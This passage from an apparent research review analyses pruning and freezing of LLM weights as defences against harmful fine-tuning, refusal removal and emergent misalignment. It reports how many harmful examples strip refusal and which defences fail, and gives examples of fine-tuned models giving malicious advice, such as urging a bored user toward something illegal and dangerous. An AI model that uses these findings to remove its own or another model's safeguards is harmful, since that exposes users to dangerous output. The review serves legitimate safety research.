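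Another audience member said the method might be unreliable, which could explain why Llama and Qwen differed in a related set of pruning experiments, and suggested repeating the experiments across each model family to see whether related models behave alike. Orgad agreed but said the cost of the runs had prevented it. The Qwen results above make this comparison for the trade-off between harmfulness and trivia. Their fairly orderly progression is some reassurance, but there is no comparable series for Llama.

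### Necessary weights and distinct mechanisms

If these findings hold up, and pruning a few specific weights disables harmful generation while leaving most other abilities alone, then the model needs those weights to produce harmful answers. They may not be enough on their own, and Orgad and colleagues say that their method tests only necessity. Earlier estimates from Llama's settings suggest that most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers are general-purpose ones, which B-TAP protects. The pruned weights are at most the specialised part of a much larger process.

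The small size of the set of weights is also weaker evidence that harmful generation is separable than it seems. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues on "super weights", single weights whose removal can disable an entire model, even though a model's whole command of language isn't stored in one number. A small part can be essential because everything else passes through it, or because removing it disrupts the parts that follow.

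Removing a super weight ruins all of a model's abilities, whereas models pruned of harmful-generation weights still answer trivia questions and write coherent replies to most benign requests. The argument for a distinct mechanism therefore depends on how much survives pruning, not on how few weights are removed. Pruned models do get worse at following instructions and at answering harmless questions near forbidden subjects, which is both a practical problem and evidence against a clean boundary between harmful generation and other abilities.

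### Searching for the mechanism's location

If the pruned weights were a bottleneck at one step of the computation, pruning them in a few neighbouring layers should work as well as pruning them everywhere. The revised study tests this for both refusal and harmful generation. The experimenters took the weights they had chosen for the whole model and pruned only those within a range of consecutive layers. A range counted as successful if pruning it gave a StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the score from pruning the full set. They decided beforehand that a mechanism would count as localised only if a successful range covered no more than a quarter of the layers.

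They began by testing each half of the model. If one half succeeded, they split it again and then trimmed the remaining range one layer at a time. If neither half did, they slid a window half the length of the model across every position, then searched inside the best window with a quarter-length one.

The search quickly found a short range for refusal in every model. The scores come from HEx-PHI requests without any further attack, so a high score means pruning has disabled refusal.

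| Model | Layers | Smallest successful range | Score for the range | Score for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 24–29 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 40–46 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Harmful generation was not confined to a narrow range of layers. In Llama, pruning layers 2 to 17 lowered the score in the combined test to 0.32, about the same as pruning across all layers (0.35). Pruning the best eight-layer window within that range lowered it only to 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In both Qwen models, pruning even half the layers was not enough. The best 24-layer range in the smaller one gave a score of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for all 48 layers.

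Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal works like a gate at one point in the model, while the weights that produce harmful answers are spread much more widely. They acknowledge that this counts against the idea that pruning cuts one step on a pathway. The conclusion also departs from the first version of their paper, which called harmfulness a "localized" mechanism. It is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck Orgad described in the talk, unless that bottleneck extends through half the model.

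The comparison between the two searches isn't quite fair, because the experimenters searched for refusal with the 2024 method of Wei and colleagues, which prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as B-TAP. If those weights are spread evenly, five of Llama's 32 layers contain about 400 times as many pruned weights as the entire harmful-generation set. Refusal may look more localised partly because the experimenters pruned far more weights from each layer. It would be fairer to choose the harmful-generation weights again within each range of layers and prune more of them, or to search for refusal with the much smaller set from the opposite end of B-TAP's ranking.

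### A study that found no separate safety subspace

The conclusion of Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* seems to contradict the findings above. They looked for directions in a model's weights that affect only safety. If such directions existed, a developer could fine-tune a model and then remove the part of the change that damaged its safety.

They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the change that training had made. A singular value decomposition then gave the k directions in which that change was largest, as the columns of a matrix U. They also did this for models that they had tuned only for safety. For any later fine-tuning update Δ, the part that lies along those directions is

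Δ∥ = UUᵀΔ

and the remainder is Δ − UUᵀΔ. If the directions were specific to safety, Δ∥ should contain most of the effect of harmful fine-tuning and little of the effect of useful fine-tuning.

Keeping only Δ∥ made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective than keeping the same amount of the update along random directions. Changes along the Δ∥ directions have large effects in both kinds of training. The researchers then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples and tried to remove the harmful part of the update by projection. In Qwen2.5-3B, the full update raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. One projected version scored 69% and 1.83, keeping about two thirds of both increases.

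Two further comparisons supported the same conclusion. In the chat models, the update from harmful training shared more of its main directions with the update from useful training than with the one from the original safety training. The models' internal activity on one set of harmful prompts also sometimes overlapped less with their activity on another harmful set than with their activity on mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. Their results on weights also held for a model they had tuned for safety with direct preference optimization alone, the kind of training that seems to sharpen the separation in Olmo 3.

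The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they looked for different things. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the broad directions that dominate a training update, whereas B-TAP picks out roughly 40,000 scattered weights in Llama, an average of about 180 per matrix, which would barely register in those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also analysed changes made after pretraining, when a model has already acquired most of its ability to write harmful answers. Their evidence is a serious problem for defences that filter fine-tuning updates through a safety subspace, but it has little bearing on whether a sparse set of weights can be used to disable an existing ability.

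The choice of data seems to matter even among methods based on directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate subspace in five models, including Llama 2 7B. Wei and colleagues, however, removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal with little loss of accuracy by using directions from the model's outputs on refusals and benign answers.

Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The five models have between one and seven billion weights. They include Qwen2.5 models of the two sizes at which Orgad and colleagues found that pruning either failed to separate harmful generation or did so only with a loss on benign tasks. Nobody has yet run the subspace tests on the 14- and 32-billion-weight models, where pruning separates harmful generation best.

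## Pruning before or after harmful fine-tuning

Some companies fine-tune their models on data that customers supply. If some of that data is harmful, the fine-tuned model may answer requests that the original refused. The company can prune the model after fine-tuning, when the damage is already in the weights, or beforehand, so that the harmful data does less damage. Pruning beforehand is harder because the company must guess which weights the data will affect, and fine-tuning may undo the pruning.

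### Antidote: pruning the finished model

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, a preprint that later appeared at the ICML 2025 machine-learning conference, proposed pruning once at the end. The company first trains a model to answer harmful prompts safely, then fine-tunes it on the customer's data. Finally, it scores every weight on a set of harmful examples and zeroes the highest-scoring fraction:

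w̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ ŵ

ŵ is the list of fine-tuned weights, and the mask m has a 1 for each weight to prune and a 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Antidote scores weights with Wanda, which, unlike B-TAP's signed score, doesn't show whether a weight makes a harmful answer more or less likely. Antidote also doesn't exempt weights that matter for benign answers, and it prunes far more of the model. Huang and colleagues give 20% of the weights as their usual setting, although their comparison of settings attributes the usual result to 10%. Even 10% is at least 10,000 times the share that B-TAP removes.

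The researchers tested Antidote on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They did the safety training themselves, using 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, normally 20% of them harmful, and used 2,000 other harmful examples to score the weights. A moderation model judged the answers to 1,000 new harmful instructions, and the table gives the percentage it flagged as unsafe.

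| Model | Task | Unsafe answers, unpruned | Unsafe answers, pruned | Task score, unpruned | Task score, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | film reviews (SST-2) | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | news topics (AG News) | 79.6 | 69.5 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 73.8 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
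| Mistral-7B | film reviews | 80.3 | 64.8 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-7B | film reviews | 80.9 | 59.4 | 96.2 | 94.0 |

Pruning lowered the unsafe rate by 10 to 22 percentage points, but every model still gave unsafe answers most of the time. Performance fell slightly on film reviews and much more on mathematics, where Llama lost more than a quarter of its accuracy even though Huang and colleagues pruned only 5% of the weights for that task.

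The rates are high partly because the baseline was high. When the film-review data contained no harmful examples, Llama still gave unsafe answers 52.3% of the time. Adding 20% harmful examples raised this by 27 percentage points, and Antidote reversed a little over half of the rise. A commercial chat model would start from a much lower rate, and the experiments don't show how well Antidote would work on one.

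### Longer and more aggressive training

The main argument for pruning after fine-tuning is that it should work however the harmful weights formed. Huang and colleagues found that defences applied earlier tended to fail when the customer fine-tuned with a high learning rate or for many epochs (passes through the data). They varied both settings on the mathematics task and the share of harmful examples on film reviews, using Llama-2-7B throughout.

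| Setting | Unsafe answers, unpruned | Unsafe answers, pruned | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful data | 52.3 | 52.9 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| 5% harmful | 76.7 | 61.2 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| 50% harmful | 80.2 | 64.5 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 | 53.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 | 65.6 | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| Learning rate 10⁻³ | 79.8 | 68.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 |
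| 1 epoch | 76.5 | 61.5 | 21.0 | 13.6 |
| 10 epochs | 79.9 | 66.6 | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| 40 epochs | 78.7 | 63.6 | 24.6 | 13.9 |

Antidote's benefit was fairly steady once there was damage to repair. It shrank somewhat at the highest learning rate, but Lisa, a competing method that alternates between safety data and the customer's data during fine-tuning, did much worse there. Lisa's unsafe rate rose from 52.3% at the lowest learning rate to 77.3% at the highest, almost as bad as having no defence. However, Lisa kept more mathematical accuracy at the highest rate, 24.7% against Antidote's 20.4%.

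Pruning more weights lowers the unsafe rate further but also reduces accuracy. On film reviews, pruning 1% of the weights left 73.6% of answers unsafe and accuracy at 95.0%. Pruning 25% lowered the unsafe rate to 57.0%, but accuracy fell to 80.1%, which is poor for a task with two possible answers.

### Whether Antidote finds harmful weights

Huang and colleagues call the weights they remove "harmful parameters", but their own controls only weakly support this description. In one control, they calculated the scores from benign examples instead of harmful ones. Averaged over four shares of harmful training data, the unsafe rate was 68.5% with benign examples and 67.4% with harmful ones. The rate was slightly lower with harmful examples at all four shares, so the difference may be real, but it is tiny compared with the total effect of pruning.

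They also tried using no examples, so each weight's score was just its size. Pruning the largest weights left 72.1% of answers unsafe, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples. Without pruning, the rate in their similar experiments was usually 78% to 80%. About two thirds of the reduction achieved with harmful examples therefore seems to come from removing large weights, whatever those weights do.

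Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea* that adding random perturbations to a fine-tuned model could undo its harmful behaviour, though the model also got worse at its task. The random control of Orgad and colleagues had no effect, but it zeroed less than a thousandth of a percent of the weights. A much larger disturbance could easily weaken what a model learned during brief fine-tuning.

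Some of the apparent safety gain may also come from damage to the model. A moderation model that labels answers safe or unsafe will probably pass an answer that is too garbled to be harmful, and Huang and colleagues do not report coherence. However, they found that pruning brought the models' internal activity on the safety data closer to its state before fine-tuning, so Antidote does seem to restore some of the earlier safety training. It is still poor evidence that harmful behaviour depends on identifiable weights.

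### Harmless training after pruning

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning a model keeps it safer when it is later trained on harmless data. They used B-TAP to remove the harmful-generation weights, then fine-tuned the pruned models for one epoch on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then measured StrongREJECT scores on HEx-PHI requests without prefilling or refusal ablation.

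In this table, the scores before fine-tuning come from the English control in the tests of translated requests, which used the same categories of harm.

| Model | Unpruned, before Dolly | Unpruned, after Dolly | Pruned, before Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

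After training on Dolly, all three pruned models were less harmful than their unpruned counterparts, by 88% for Llama, 59% for the smaller Qwen model and 32% for the larger one. Orgad and colleagues also write that harmfulness increased significantly less in the pruned models. This is clearly true of Llama, whose score rose by 0.03 with pruning and 0.27 without, and probably true of the smaller Qwen model. It doesn't seem to be true of the larger one, whose score rose by 0.14 with pruning and 0.13 without. Its pruned version was still less harmful after training only because it started with a lower score.

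Even for Llama, it's unclear what pruning protected. Pruning makes these models refuse more, and a model that starts out refusing more may still do so after ordinary training. Repeating the test with refusal ablated would show whether the ability to write harmful answers had also stayed low.

Since Orgad and colleagues do not report holding pruned weights at zero in any of their fine-tuning, training may also have restored some of them. On Dolly they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

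W′ = W + s · BA

Training adjusts only B and A, and s is a fixed scaling factor, normally 16/128 = 0.125 with their settings. A pruned entry of W therefore stays zero in the stored matrix. But the model computes with W′, whose entry in the same place is s · (BA)ᵢⱼ, which training can set to any value, so the pruned weight can effectively become nonzero again.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA's B and A together hold about a million trainable weights, while B-TAP prunes an average of 180 or more weights per matrix in Llama. LoRA could therefore rebuild much of what pruning removed. Training on Dolly does little to encourage this, since none of its examples reward harmful answers. Deliberate training on harmful examples is a much tougher test of the pruning.

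### Preventing emergent misalignment

Stronger refusal does little to protect against emergent misalignment, because the affected models give malicious answers to innocent questions, such as those about relationships or boredom.

Orgad and colleagues tested pruning against this with three sets of bad advice from earlier work by Turner and colleagues, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. Each set has 6,000 examples. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used B-TAP to score weights on those answers, pruned the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They then compared this model with the fine-tuned copy, which had the same training but no pruning.

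Each model answered eight open-ended questions in two formats, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and fell outside the subject of the training data. The last condition matters because one question is about how to make money quickly, and a reckless answer from a model trained on reckless financial advice doesn't show that misalignment has spread beyond that subject.

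Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the pruning data and the training data covered the same subject. It worked about as well in most other combinations, such as pruning with sports advice and then training on medical advice. Pruning random weights of similar size did not reduce emergent misalignment.

In one example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on financial advice told a bored user to try something illegal and dangerous, and GPT-4o rated the answer 1 for alignment. The pruned version, after the same fine-tuning, suggested daydreaming about big life changes, and its answer was rated 64.

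The transfer between subjects makes the method more practical. A company usually can't obtain a customer's bad data in advance, but it might be able to prune with one kind of bad advice and gain some protection against others. The three sets are quite similar, though, since they all consist of confident, harmful advice in reply to ordinary questions. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code, the data with which Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, because only the coding versions of these model families show the effect. It is therefore unknown whether pruning with bad advice would help against very different data.

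The results for matching subjects probably overstate the benefit of pruning a little. Orgad and colleagues chose the p and q that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment after training on the same subject, while allowing TriviaQA accuracy to fall by up to 10%. With only eight questions, some settings will do well by luck. The transfer results are a better test because the researchers did not choose the settings for those combinations, although they used the same questions.

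The coherence requirement could also make pruning look better than it is. If pruning made a model's answers less coherent, fewer would count as emergent misalignment, even if the model was no better aligned. The published examples from pruned models are highly coherent, with scores of 86 or more, but Orgad and colleagues selected them as illustrations. Average coherence scores for each experimental condition would show whether pruning reduced coherence.

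### The narrow behaviour remains

Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models still learn the bad advice during fine-tuning, so pruning does not reduce emergent misalignment by preventing that learning. They gave the models the 1,000 prompts from the pruning set and had a version of Command A rate how strongly each answer showed the bad behaviour, from 0 to 10. The models averaged at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the pruned and unpruned models had nearly the same high scores.

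This was a demanding test, because they had selected the pruned weights using those same prompts. The model must have learned the bad advice through other weights or rebuilt the pruned ones, but the behaviour spread less than before. That supports the view that the pruned weights help misalignment spread from one subject to another.

A pruned model that is then fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice will still give dangerous medical advice, though it is less likely to give malicious answers on other topics. A company with bad training data would still need to find and remove the bad examples.

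Most benchmark scores held up. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lost a significant amount of coding ability when the researchers pruned it with the extreme-sports data. They suggest that this loss may be an artefact of the settings, and the published settings are consistent with that explanation.

| Pruning data for Qwen2.5-14B | Share protected (p) | Share considered for pruning (q) |
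|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Extreme sports | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| Financial advice | 0.005% | 0.001% |

The sports setting is the most aggressive of the three because it combines the weaker protection with the larger pool of candidates. The selection rule used only trivia and misalignment, so it would not have reflected the loss.

### How the explanation changed

The first version of the study not only reported that pruning helped but also stated in its abstract that "this compression explains emergent misalignment". According to that account, safety training compresses the ability to produce harmful content into a small set of weights that all kinds of harm share. Training on bad advice in one area changes those weights, so harmful behaviour appears in other areas too.

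If the account is right and the weights behind answers to harmful requests also cause emergent misalignment, pruning them should prevent it. But the experiments with bad advice did not test this, because the researchers had also used bad advice to choose which weights to prune. The experiments showed that the three kinds of bad advice have something in common, though this may not be the mechanism that generates malware or hate speech.

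In the revised version, Orgad and colleagues test this directly by pruning the harmful-generation weights from models and then fine-tuning the models on each set of bad advice. They report an "occasional rather than consistent" reduction in emergent misalignment, much smaller than when they used bad advice for the pruning. They now treat compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment as distinct phenomena, as Betley and colleagues had suggested.

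Pruning the weights chosen with bad advice worked, even though fine-tuning could have rebuilt them too. Rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain why pruning the harmful-generation weights was less effective. The number of weights is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama, where Orgad and colleagues used the same p and q for harmful requests, sports advice and financial advice. However, they tuned the settings for bad advice to reduce emergent misalignment and tuned the others for a different purpose. This difference probably exaggerates the gap but seems unlikely to account for all of it.

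The correction seems right, because complying with a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to an innocent question. B-TAP finds weights that support particular answers to particular prompts, so there was no strong reason to expect the same weights in both cases. The sets of weights for the three kinds of bad advice overlap more with one another than with the set for TriviaQA, which is consistent with a shared mechanism for emergent misalignment. But trivia answers are a weak comparison here too. Good medical or financial advice would be a better one, because it would show how much of the overlap comes from giving advice at all.

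### Constraining the model during training

A developer can also intervene throughout training instead of pruning once beforehand. *BLOCK-EM* (February 2026) constrains a set of the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity rather than individual weights, while the model learns from the bad data. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned when training went on long enough.

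That figure is a best case, and the two studies measure different interventions, so it doesn't show that constraining features works better than pruning. The return of the effect is more informative, because it suggests that a model can become broadly misaligned by another route even while the developer is blocking the original one. Pruning without a freeze should be at least as vulnerable, since it doesn't restrain the model during training. Orgad and colleagues do not report how their pruned models behave under longer training, so the reduction they found may be temporary.

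## Freezing weights during fine-tuning

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can freeze some weights while training the others on the customer's data. Researchers have mostly used this to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests. It has helped in some tests with ordinary data or a few harmful examples, but it has largely failed with a hundred harmful examples.

### What a frozen weight protects

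Freezing uses a mask M with one entry per weight, 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for a trainable one. Every training step multiplies the slope by the mask:

new Wᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ − η · Mᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ

A weight with Mᵢⱼ = 0 keeps its value throughout training. The mask has to cover the whole update, because common optimizers such as AdamW also shrink each weight slightly at every step, regardless of its gradient. With LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to W, a developer can freeze a whole layer by leaving LoRA out of it. Freezing single weights is harder because each trainable number in the thin matrices affects an entire row or column of the product, so the developer would have to mask the product itself.

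Freezing the weights that refusal depends on doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing, because fine-tuning can still change the other weights. Suppose a model refuses whenever r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and a harmful request gives x₁ = x₂ = 1. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, r is 2 and the model refuses. A developer who finds that refusal depends on w₁ might freeze it. Harmful training can then move w₂ to −3, which makes r equal to −1, and the model complies although w₁ is still 2.

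### Refusal weights, layers and pruned weights

Developers can freeze individual refusal weights, whole neurons or entire layers, all with the aim of keeping the model declining harmful requests.

Holding pruned harmful-generation weights at zero during fine-tuning would serve a different purpose, to stop training from rebuilding what pruning removed. None of the freezing studies discussed below reports trying this, so whether it works is an open question.

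Holding the pruned weights at zero during fine-tuning would be an easy experiment. The mask would cover so few weights that it should barely limit what else the model can learn. The experiment would also help explain why pruned models still learned the bad advice in the experiments on emergent misalignment. If they learned it just as quickly with the pruned weights frozen, they must be able to learn it through other weights.

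### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024) make the theoretical case for freezing in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They propose that when a model can already carry out harmful requests, safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Because the choice is only two-way, a small set of units might be enough to support it.

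A unit here is a neuron or channel together with the weights attached to it. Li and Kim scored each unit j by how much its activity xⱼ varies over a set of examples:

Iⱼ = variance of xⱼ · ‖Wⱼ‖²

Wⱼ is the list of weights that pass on the unit's activity. A unit that responds nearly the same way to every example gets a low score.

Li and Kim scored each unit on ordinary tasks and again on safety examples. Units with low scores on both are redundant. Units that matter mainly for ordinary tasks are utility-critical, those that matter mainly for safety are safety-critical, and those that contribute to both are complex. To set the size of each group, they pruned different shares of the units and measured which ability declined.

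In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the units were safety-critical, 13.3% utility-critical, 14.8% redundant and about 70.6% complex. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.4% were safety-critical. Pruning the safety-critical units raised the success rate of harmful requests, sent without a system prompt, from 18% to 84% in Llama 2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama 3. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58.3% to 56.9% in Llama 2 and from 61.2% to 57.6% in Llama 3.

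Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, turned more than half of its safety-critical units into complex ones. Li and Kim concluded that fine-tuning improves performance on a new task partly by converting units that had supported safety, and that freezing those units should prevent the conversion.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets not meant to be harmful. They froze the safety-critical units along with either the top 6% of complex units or all of them. The table gives the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI requests that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

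| Model | Training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and 6% of complex frozen | Safety-critical and all complex frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| | Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| | Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

The larger freeze prevented about three quarters of the increase in the best case and about a fifth in the worst. It also froze roughly 72% of Llama 2's units, which is hard to call a small set. The smaller freeze supports the hypothesis better, since it achieved more than half of the protection on Alpaca with less than a tenth of the units. But Li and Kim trained for one epoch under the larger freeze before switching to the smaller one, so some of the benefit may have come from that epoch.

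They argue that which units are frozen matters more than how many, because LoRA and two other methods that train few weights damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. After LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, 25.2% of Llama 2's answers were highly harmful. This shows that training few weights isn't enough to protect refusal. However, LoRA can alter the output of every layer it is attached to, so freezing the same share of randomly chosen units would be a fairer comparison.

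### Freezing a band of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes freezing a small band of neighbouring layers instead of scattered units. These layers, in the middle of the model, are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. The method, called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), masks their gradients and trains the rest of the model. The published bands are layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (22% of its 32 layers) and layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat (28% of its 32 layers).

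According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, SPPFT largely preserved refusal in its original tests, while full fine-tuning destroyed it. Those tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teach a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They did not use plain harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

### Freezing refusal weights in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing offered little protection even when the training data were harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca and froze different shares of its weights, starting with those that scored highest for refusal. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model no longer refused.

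| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights cut the rate by more than half when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, but made little difference with 50 or more. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism, which would be easy if that mechanism occupies only a small part of the model.

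Li and Kim present their result as a contrast with this one, but the disagreement may come from the training more than from the choice of units. Both studies fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on Alpaca and measured how often it answered AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. With nothing frozen, the rate reached 94% in the earlier study but only 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Their larger freeze reduced the 5.3% to 2.1%, a real improvement, but on mild damage. It doesn't show that freezing their units would have worked under the far more destructive training in the earlier study, where freezing a similar share of the model failed.

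### A hundred harmful examples

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides a harder test because its training data consist entirely of harmful requests and compliant answers. To locate the damage, the researchers first fine-tuned six models on this data. They then ran each one beside its original on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the original's. If the model then refused, the layers above could still produce a refusal when they received the right input.

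Refusal returned fairly abruptly at a certain depth. The researchers defined the recovery depth as the shallowest layer at which refusal reached half its maximum. They then froze every layer up to roughly that depth and repeated the training. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model.

The table gives percentages for AdvBench requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Llama-Guard judged whether the answers were unsafe. Each range covers three runs.

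| Model | Layers frozen | Refused, original model | Refused, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
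| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Freezing half or more of the layers left refusal near zero in all six models, but it made the answers less harmful. The share of answers that Llama-Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. The control had little or no such effect in most models, so the position of the frozen layers matters. Most answers were still unsafe in nearly every model.

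The result did not depend on LoRA, since full fine-tuning of Llama with the same 18 layers frozen also reduced refusal to between 0% and 1%. The researchers then tested SPPFT's published layer bands on the four models they were reported for. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal was at most 19%, and none of the bands did clearly better than an equally wide band elsewhere in the model. These findings don't contradict SPPFT's original results, but they limit them to milder training data.

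SPPFT may also protect a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that harmful training leaves largely intact. In the same study, a classifier trained on the original models' internal activity could still separate the two kinds of prompt after harmful training. It scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Base models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so the distinction seems to come mostly from pretraining. Preserving it is of little use if later layers no longer turn it into a refusal.

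### Where the damage goes

In Llama, freezing enough of the early layers moved the recovery depth to later layers. Without freezing, it was layer 15, counting from zero, and freezing layers 0 to 5 left it there. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to 29 or 30. Training also changed the unfrozen layers about 1.6 times as much per trainable matrix as in the unrestricted run.

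In the other five models, the recovery depth after freezing was two to nine layers above the boundary. The recovery depth therefore shows where the damage occurred in a particular run, and further training can do similar damage elsewhere.

Even freezing all but the last layer didn't reliably preserve refusal. Four of the models refused at most 13% of requests after fine-tuning. The two OLMo models were exceptions, and the larger one refused 90% to 96% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. Qwen refused at most 10% of requests, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. Refusal rates alone would suggest that freezing failed in Qwen, although it prevented almost all of the harmful output.

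### How much harmful data freezing can withstand

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. Five harmful examples reduced unprotected Llama's refusal rate to 5% or less, but with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the rate stayed between 91% and 96%. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept almost all of its refusal after 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of theirs.

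A company is more likely to receive a customer's dataset with a few harmful examples mixed in. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on sets of 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful.

| Harmful share | Refused, nothing frozen | Refused, layers 0–17 frozen | Refused, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 | 78–94 | 8–16 |
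| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 | 82–98 | 42–66 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 | 98–100 | 64–86 |

When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model with frozen weights refused most harmful requests, while the model without freezing almost never refused. At 15%, most of that benefit was gone. The researchers conclude that freezing protects against accidental contamination but not against a customer who chooses how much harmful data to include.

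The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. Each dataset had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful examples and 15% meant fifteen. This fits the results for purely harmful data, where freezing protected the model with ten examples but not with 25. A real dataset of 5,000 examples with 5% harmful would contain 250 harmful examples, so freezing might fail there despite the low percentage. Varying the dataset size while keeping the share fixed would test this.

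These results also help explain why the earlier studies disagree. A little training damages refusal by the easiest route, which freezing can block. With more training, or more aggressive training, the model can lose refusal by another route. Harmful examples probably speed this up because each one trains the model to comply, but harmless data can have the same effect, as the Llama 2 results of Wei and colleagues show.

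### What freezing costs

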